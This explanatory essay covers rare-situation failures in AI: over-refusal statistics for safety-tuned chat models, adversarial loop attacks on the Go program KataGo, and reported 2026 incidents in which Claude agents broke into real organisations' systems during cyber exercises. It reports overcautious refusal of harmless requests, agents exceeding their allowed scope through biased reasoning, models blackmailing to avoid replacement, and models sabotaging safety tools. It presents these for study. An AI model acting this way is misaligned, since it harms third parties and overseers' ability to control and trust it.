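| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
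| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers overall. Some of its advantage may come from the data, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

Over-refusal can have two causes. A cautious model may understand the requests but refuse whenever it has some doubt, in which case it should refuse most harmful requests too. Gemma trained with ORPO fits this description fairly well. Or the model may be reacting to surface signs, so that it refuses harmless requests that sound bad and answers harmful ones that sound innocent. Llama after supervised fine-tuning made both kinds of error. It refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts but at most 52.2% of those in WildJailbreak, since it gave harmful answers to the other 47.8%. The small gap between these figures means little, because the first comes from a search for refusal phrases and the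 second from a safety classifier. But a model that judged harm well would refuse far more of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones.

Written reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models compared with plain supervised fine-tuning, most of all in Gemma. When asked where to buy a can of Coke, Gemma first wrote that this was a simple question about a common product. But written reasoning can also lead to the wrong response. When asked for posts insinuating that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd, Llama wrote that the request was only for creative and persuasive writing, and complied.

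Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that much over-refusal comes from the binding. The ordinary Gemma 2 9B chat model refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts, but the classifier that read its activations wrongly flagged only 0.4%. The classifier has an easier task, because it can use activations from partway through the answer, whereas the model usually starts either refusing or complying in its first words.

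### Three properties that no method combined

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how each method had changed the models internally. No method provided all three of the properties they looked for. The first was that refusal is spread out, so that it doesn't depend on a few fragile components. The second was that a model can be made safer without reducing its general ability. The third was that developers can correct its safety behavior with small, local changes.

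To test the second property, the researchers pushed the activations of whole layers toward refusal. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, a strong push lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Gemma kept its accuracy under similar pushes. Pushing the reasoning-trained version at the layers where its refusal signal was strongest reduced harmful answers on a sample of WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%. However, even before the push, that version scored about 43% on the knowledge questions, compared with about 53% for the supervised one. It also has to write out its reasoning before every answer.

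Local corrections worked less well. In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, many components contributed about equally to refusals, and adjusting a single attention head barely changed the rate of harmful answers. But pushing whole layers of the ORPO version away from refusal reduced its over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

Spread-out refusal conflicts with easy local correction, because changing one of many equal contributors has little effect. There is no similar reason why general ability should suffer, and the results on that point varied by model. The Llama versions scored only 28.5% to 35.5% on the four-choice questions before any intervention, when guessing would give 25%, so they had little ability to lose. Nguyen and colleagues ran each intervention once, on models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and suggest that larger models may differ.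 The three properties conflicted in these models under these methods, but a better method might avoid the conflict.

"Spread out" here refers to the network's components, so a refusal could involve every layer and still occur only in the first few words of an answer. The behavioral tests began with a user's request and let the model write the whole answer, so they don't show which method best teaches a model to stop partway through. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning on a model's own answers or combine reasoning with preference tuning. Ma and colleagues used a method close to that combination, rewarding a model for the decision it reaches after writing an assessment. It made the models much safer, but over-refusal at least doubled.

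## Go programs that misread a rare formation

Developers train chat models with several aims at once, and none of the scores they use fully accounts for harm. The board game Go avoids both complications. A Go program's only aim is to win, and it can practice against itself for as long as its developers can pay for the computing. The best programs are far stronger than any human, yet they badly misjudge one rare formation, and a skilled human can learn to beat them by using it.

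### Groups, life and loops

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent capture, and dead if the opponent can force it. Players have to judge many moves ahead whether a group is alive, because losing a large group usually loses the game.

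Most groups branch like a tree. A cyclic group loops back and connects to itself, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside. It follows the same rules as any other group. Its owner can often save it by capturing the stones inside, which opens new liberties.

KataGo, the program studied in most of this research, combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates the chance of winning from a position and suggests moves. The search explores possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it explores before each move. KataGo learns by self-play, in which it plays both sides. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates match the results of these games and its suggestions match the moves favored by the search.

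This training fully accounts for the stakes, because a mistake that loses the game counts as a whole lost game. But it weights each kind of position by how often it occurs. If the program estimates a 99% chance of winning a game that it goes on to lose, the cross-entropy loss for that estimate is about 4.6. If loops caused this in one game in 100,000, they would add only 0.000046 to the average loss. That frequency is hypothetical, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites KataGo's creator, David Wu, as saying that such groups are normally very rare.

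Self-play can also hide the mistake. Suppose the network overestimates how safe loops are. It won't defend its own loops, but its opponent uses the same network and won't attack them either, so few games end with the capture that would correct the estimate. Similarly, a chat model that always refuses right away gets little practice at recovering from a bad start.

### How to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early and end the game. After they blocked this with a fixed rule about passing, the next adversary learned to win by using loops. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

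In a typical game, the adversary formed a small, dead-looking group at move 20. KataGo enclosed it, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the enclosing stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved this loop of stones with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

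The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays ordinary Go like a novice and loses to human amateurs.

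More search helps in some positions. In ten positions where KataGo had its last chance to win, it chose a losing move every time at 1,600 visits but found a winning one in eight at 500,000. In five harder positions, even a billion visits weren't enough to find a winning move. A search corrects a wrong estimate most easily when it reaches the capture itself, and the adversary learned to set its traps further ahead. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million visits.

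One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on a public Go server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

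People have also used loops to beat other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited loops before they did. A situation that is rare in training and ordinary use can become common once someone has a reason to produce it.

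### What the activations show

To see how the network processes loops, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The loop was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the living groups and the best moves were the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

The clearest internal difference was in layer 26, where two or three of the 256 channels, each holding one activation per point, differed across the whole board. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. Moving a stone had no such effect when the loop was already broken in both positions, so the channels seem to respond to the loop and not to small changes in general. They also differed when the loop was safe anyway, though less strongly.

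The network therefore carries some information about whether a loop is complete. But Wang and colleagues didn't test whether silencing these channels removes the misjudgment, and they caution that its root cause may lie elsewhere.

Wu has suggested that the error may come from counting the same liberties more than once. As information spreads from stone to stone through the layers, a liberty's effect can travel all the way around a loop and return to where it started. If the network doesn't detect the repetition, it may count the liberty again. A loop with 5 liberties, each counted three times, would look as safe as a group with 15. However, KataGo already receives liberty counts as inputs, so the double counting would have to affect some broader estimate of safety that the network computes later.

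### Making the rare formation common

The most direct remedy for rarity is to train on the situation more often. In December 2022, Wu began a form of adversarial training in which about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with loops that he had picked by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary started winning again.

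In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on later versions of KataGo. By then, loops appeared in a few tenths of a percent of its training games. The table shows the share of games won by the adversary trained against each version.

| KataGo version | Training on loops | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
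|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

The adversaries trained in different ways, so the increase after May 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary for the December 2023 version happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

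In February 2024, Wu added positions from the older attack that had won 65% of its games. Against the May version, that attack won only 3% at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and it found a new attack with a larger loop. Training the May version had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

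KataGo also had a weakness that didn't involve loops. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits but worked much less well against deeper search. After Wu added examples, it won none of 200 games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

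Training on a few selected positions might not be enough. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat the earlier adversaries too. But each new adversary used loops differently. Some made the loop larger or smaller, and others moved it or changed the stones inside. The last adversary beat the final version in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A human player who knew how to stop one of these variations would almost certainly know how to stop them all.

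Loops were no longer rare in this training, so a general lack of loops can't explain why the final version still lost. But each new variation was still rare, because it had never appeared in the training data. As with the chat models that practiced recovering from harmful text, training on some variations gave only limited protection against others.

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack. A separate adversary, which hadn't trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary's win rate had fallen much less with deeper search. But the extra robustness reduced KataGo's ordinary strength, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the one it had started from. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

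### Changing the architecture

KataGo and the other programs in these studies probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method then fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, a network in which each layer can combine information from anywhere on the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play until it reached the level of top professionals.

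An adversary trained against the transformer beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The size of the board does not explain the error, which also occurred on an 11 by 11 board. In one position with a loop on that board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, although Black should win. Replacing one stone to break the loop lowered the estimate to 1.7%.

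Architecture may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary played both networks from 24 starting positions that contained loops. It won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and many of KataGo's repairs had also worked until someone trained a new adversary against them.

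Self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness, because Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million human games and the convolutional one still misjudged loops. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since an opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration. But human games, like self-play games, rarely contain important loops, so a lack of examples fits both results better. A weaker network might also lose these positions just because it plays worse in general.

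KataGo is moving to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and the developers announced on August 25 that self-play would soon switch to them. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply to the new networks. But their own transformer had the weakness too, so the switch may not remove it.

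### One method or many rules

A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concept of a living group, with one or two errors that more training could remove. Or it may have so many miscalibrations that a new adversary can always find another.

The single-stone changes suggest that the network uses a general method that contains an error. Breaking a loop at one point reversed the network's evaluation of the whole position on different boards and in two architectures, which should seldom happen if it relied on many unrelated local rules. The same few channels responded to different loops. A shared cause would also explain why an attack on KataGo sometimes works on programs that other teams developed.

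The attempted repairs suggest that KataGo relies on a collection of local rules rather than one general method. If it used one general method, correcting that method should have protected it against most loops at once, but training on some variations left it vulnerable to others. KataGo also has weaknesses that don't involve loops. Before the original adversary learned to exploit loops, it beat a version of KataGo that played without search by attacking other large groups that were short of liberties. The gift attack doesn't need a loop either.

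These findings fit together if the original network had a general method and training added exceptions to it. Changing the method itself might raise the average loss, because it could worsen the estimates for ordinary groups, which are far more common. An exception for one kind of loop avoids this problem. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Silencing the channels in layer 26 would be a good first test, because if they belong to a general method, the network should also get worse at judging ordinary groups.

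On this account, the repair was mostly a patch that stopped attacks resembling the training examples but often failed when the loop changed in ways a human would consider unimportant. It generalized somewhat, since attacks on the final version of KataGo were harder to find and usually weaker against deep search.

Training more often on rare positions has worked better where the possibilities are more limited. The Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated opening, was a weakness of KataGo until Wu added many of its variations to training. Tseng and colleagues left these positions out when they trained their transformer, and the transformer lost a game to a professional who played the Flying Dagger. It won the next game, after he agreed to avoid that opening.

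Wu went further for ladders, which are long diagonal chases across the board, and added a separate module that works out whether the stones can escape. Wu designed this dedicated mechanism by hand because the network hadn't learned a reliable one. A module that recognizes loops might help in the same way, but developers can build such modules only for weaknesses they already know about.

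## AI agents in situations their training hardly covered

Wu could build a module for ladders because he knew that KataGo misread them. An AI agent, a model that pursues a goal through many actions, can work for a day or more and reach situations that no developer has thought of. If it has no mechanism for such a situation, its more general dispositions determine what it does. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of what those dispositions are.

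### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and they stated that the model had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products.

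- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. At one point it noted that doing this in the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down. It investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped after recognizing the name of a real company.
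- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, in four separate runs. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's system.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They were reckless, and they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. But they never tried to hide what they were doing, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise.

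### Misleading instructions

The simplest explanation is that the models did what their instructions implied. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes what happened to the false information, not to a decision by any model to break out.

Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points to test how much the information mattered. When the transcript included an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of reruns of the unedited transcript. That rate fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access wasn't permitted, and to zero when an operator message prohibited it.

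Clear instructions would therefore probably have prevented much of the harm. But the false statement about internet access can't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real. A faulty setup also can't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

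### Recognizing that a situation is real

Both models could tell whether a system was real or simulated much better than they did while working. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was investigating the question. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while a working model could leave the question aside.

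Training to minimize average loss would naturally produce a tendency to assume that everything is simulated. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so "this is a simulation" is usually the right conclusion there. Suppose one training situation in a million had real consequences. Evidence a thousand times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one would then raise the probability that the situation is real to only about 0.1%. But the fresh copies had been through the same training and still judged most of the evidence correctly. If the tendency exists, it must depend heavily on context, such as whether the model has been told that the exercise is simulated or has already acted on that assumption.

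Mythos 5 recognized more often that its target might be real, but this didn't change its behavior. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Chat models can similarly recognize harm without refusing, so in both cases recognition is only weakly tied to action.

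That binding was a little stronger in the research model. After seeing the real company's name, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. It never did so when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one, and always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Whether 5.5% is alarming depends on how independent the model's decisions are. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of making the model stop, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.945^{50}$). If the same line of reasoning settled every decision, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

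Opus 4.7 failed at a different step. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When they asked who had given that permission, it always answered that it had none. But in its own reasoning, it considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The model had the relevant knowledge, but nothing in the task prompted it to use what it knew.

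The models also gave little weight to the stakes. Mythos 5 sometimes conceded a small chance of real harm, such as 10%. When the researchers then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. A 10% chance of breaking into a stranger's systems is reason enough to stop and ask.

### A disposition to finish the task

A third explanation is that the agent relied on a disposition it had learned in ordinary work. Developers reward agents mainly for completing tasks, so persistence helps in nearly every training episode, and stopping is rarely the right choice. On this view, persistence is a general disposition that also determines what the agent does when no specific mechanism applies.

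The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers inserted a reminder telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action. The model stopped 90% of the time with no turns in between, and 55%, 45% and 40% of the time with one, two and three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A few steps of the model's own activity were therefore enough to weaken the instruction's effect. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

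The tendency also appears outside hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to cross the limits of its environment in 59% of runs on simulated programming and data tasks that required testing or crossing those limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, which the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. According to 박's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (2026), Anthropic classes most of these cases as persistence, meaning the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

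Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case in which Claude got past a paywall to reach aggregate vote counts that are normally sold. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Filling in a form is a sensible example task on most pages, but it is harmful on a page where detectives collect evidence about a killing, and random selection will occasionally pick such a page.

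These cases don't show how common such behavior is. 박 notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare actions. Anthropic thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

Some evidence counts against a simple drive to finish. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model ended the task in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was down. In reruns that started later, when it was investigating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. So these models seem to continue mainly when they have no accepted way to stop. We would also expect this from training in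 which most tasks have a solution and "this can't be done" seldom earns a reward.

It is less clear that training rewarded the biased reasoning itself. Anthropic found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If training had rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common. Episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying the setting was simulated made up about 0.025% of the total, and they also became rarer. Anthropic didn't find a root cause.

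A separate experiment shows that rewards can produce this kind of failure. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another company, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. But Mythos 5 was one of those eight, so the experiment doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did in the real incident.

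Task persistence accounts for more of the evidence than the other two explanations, especially for Mythos 5. The misleading instructions created the situation, and the models' poor use of the evidence let them stay in it.

All of this evidence is behavioral, and none of it identifies a circuit. Researchers have made refusals disappear by silencing a component, but nobody has done the same for persistence in these models. Anthropic did use a tool that translates activations into text, and found signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had written that it was simulated. But the tool's output can be fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as weak. "A disposition to finish the task" is therefore a name for a pattern of behavior that could come from one mechanism, from many, or from the character the model is playing.

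### Explained principles and firm rules

If general dispositions determine how an AI agent acts in unforeseen situations, developers can try to shape those dispositions instead of listing the situations. This is the main idea of the constitution Anthropic uses to train its general-access models, published in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The previous version was a list of standalone principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases, such as helping to create biological weapons.

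According to the constitution, rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of following. But they can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Judgment adapts better to new situations but is less predictable. Anthropic therefore prefers rules where mistakes would be severe or where it has reason to doubt the model's judgment.

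Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it more than the rule. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act accordingly in other situations. The hotline patch in the earlier example would then do harm outside the conversations it was meant for.

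Expected loss weights situations by how often they occur, which gives another argument for explanations. A rule about gas leaks gets training signal only from conversations about gas leaks, while a principle such as "consider what happens if you are wrong" gets it from every situation in which the principle makes a difference. Practice on common cases can therefore help in a rare emergency, but only if the model applies the principle there too.

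The 2026 incidents show a weakness in both approaches. The constitution's firm rules are meant for flagrant cases, in which Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is doing the forbidden thing. A model that has persuaded itself that its target is simulated won't see the case as flagrant. Under the constitution, Claude should also be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and should consider what the stakes would be if it were real. Mythos 5 needed exactly this advice, but a written principle has no effect if the model's tendency to continue what it is doing outweighs it.

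General values can also lead a model to resist instructions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Anthropic is about to release a model that seems to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop, and it helped an employee blow the whistle. Many people would approve of this, but the same willingness to rely on its own judgment would be dangerous in a model whose judgment was as biased as Mythos 5's. This is one reason the constitution generally puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values.

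### Does good character carry over?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training on principles changes behavior in unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a short set of principles against deceiving people or acting covertly. They then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, in 26 evaluations unlike the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, which is strong evidence that the training carried over to new situations. However, the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the study found that such awareness itself reduces covert actions, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

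In 2025, Anthropic reported that several companies' models would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The company now attributes this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the models were acting out a character learned in pretraining, in a situation that post-training had not covered. The Jerusalem Post reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests, after changes to the training data and methods. But this did not make the models reliable in unfamiliar scenarios, where researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

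The incident analysis includes a more direct experiment on training. Anthropic had built environments where a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic's alignment tests showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs, and employees preferred the resulting model.

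After the incidents, the researchers took a version saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider set of these environments. They compared the result with the released model on 12 simulated scenarios not used in training, scoring biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved midway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4 | 4.1 |
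| Trained with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

Practice at stopping carried over to new scenarios. But these environments reward a type of behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining the reasons for it would have helped more or less. It also involved only one pair of training runs. It does show that developers can make a rare skill common in training, as they did with loops in Go, and get some protection beyond the exact examples used.

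It is hard to predict how cautious a model will be in a situation its training hardly covered. Anthropic reran three incidents with newer models, starting just before the original model took harmful action, and counted how often the newer models held back on the next turn. Claude Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85% of reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, 75% of the research model's and 82% of Opus 4.7's. Claude Opus 5 held back in 100% of reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, almost none of the research model's and about half of Opus 4.7's. Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the research model's incident, yet its average over the three would suggest moderate caution, and its score for the Mythos 5 incident alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

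Newer models also did better in full simulations of similar exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped in a real one.

### Narrow training can also spoil character

The same generalization can also spread harmful behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

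The broad misalignment depended on the apparent motive behind the code. In a control experiment, users asked for the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. This supports Anthropic's concern that a model learns what kind of character would behave as its examples do. It also fits how gradient descent works, since a small change to a general character can make thousands of narrow examples more likely at once, and so may be easier to learn than a separate mechanism for bad code.

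OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found internal evidence for this account, which is lacking for the agent incidents. Sparse autoencoders revealed a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in models after such training. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior, so the damage is easy to undo once someone notices it.

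Ordinary training can cause a similar shift even when nobody chooses bad examples. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic experiment that used coding environments from Claude's development. The resulting model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools without being trained to do so. The paper also found that this broader misalignment largely disappeared when the training prompts described reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat at the tasks, but cheating with permission is weaker evidence of bad character.

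Developers can try to remove harmful examples before training, but a filter that checks each example separately may miss what a model learns from many of them together. A story about a ruthless character may be good fiction and contain no dangerous instructions, but a model trained on enough such stories might become somewhat ruthless itself.
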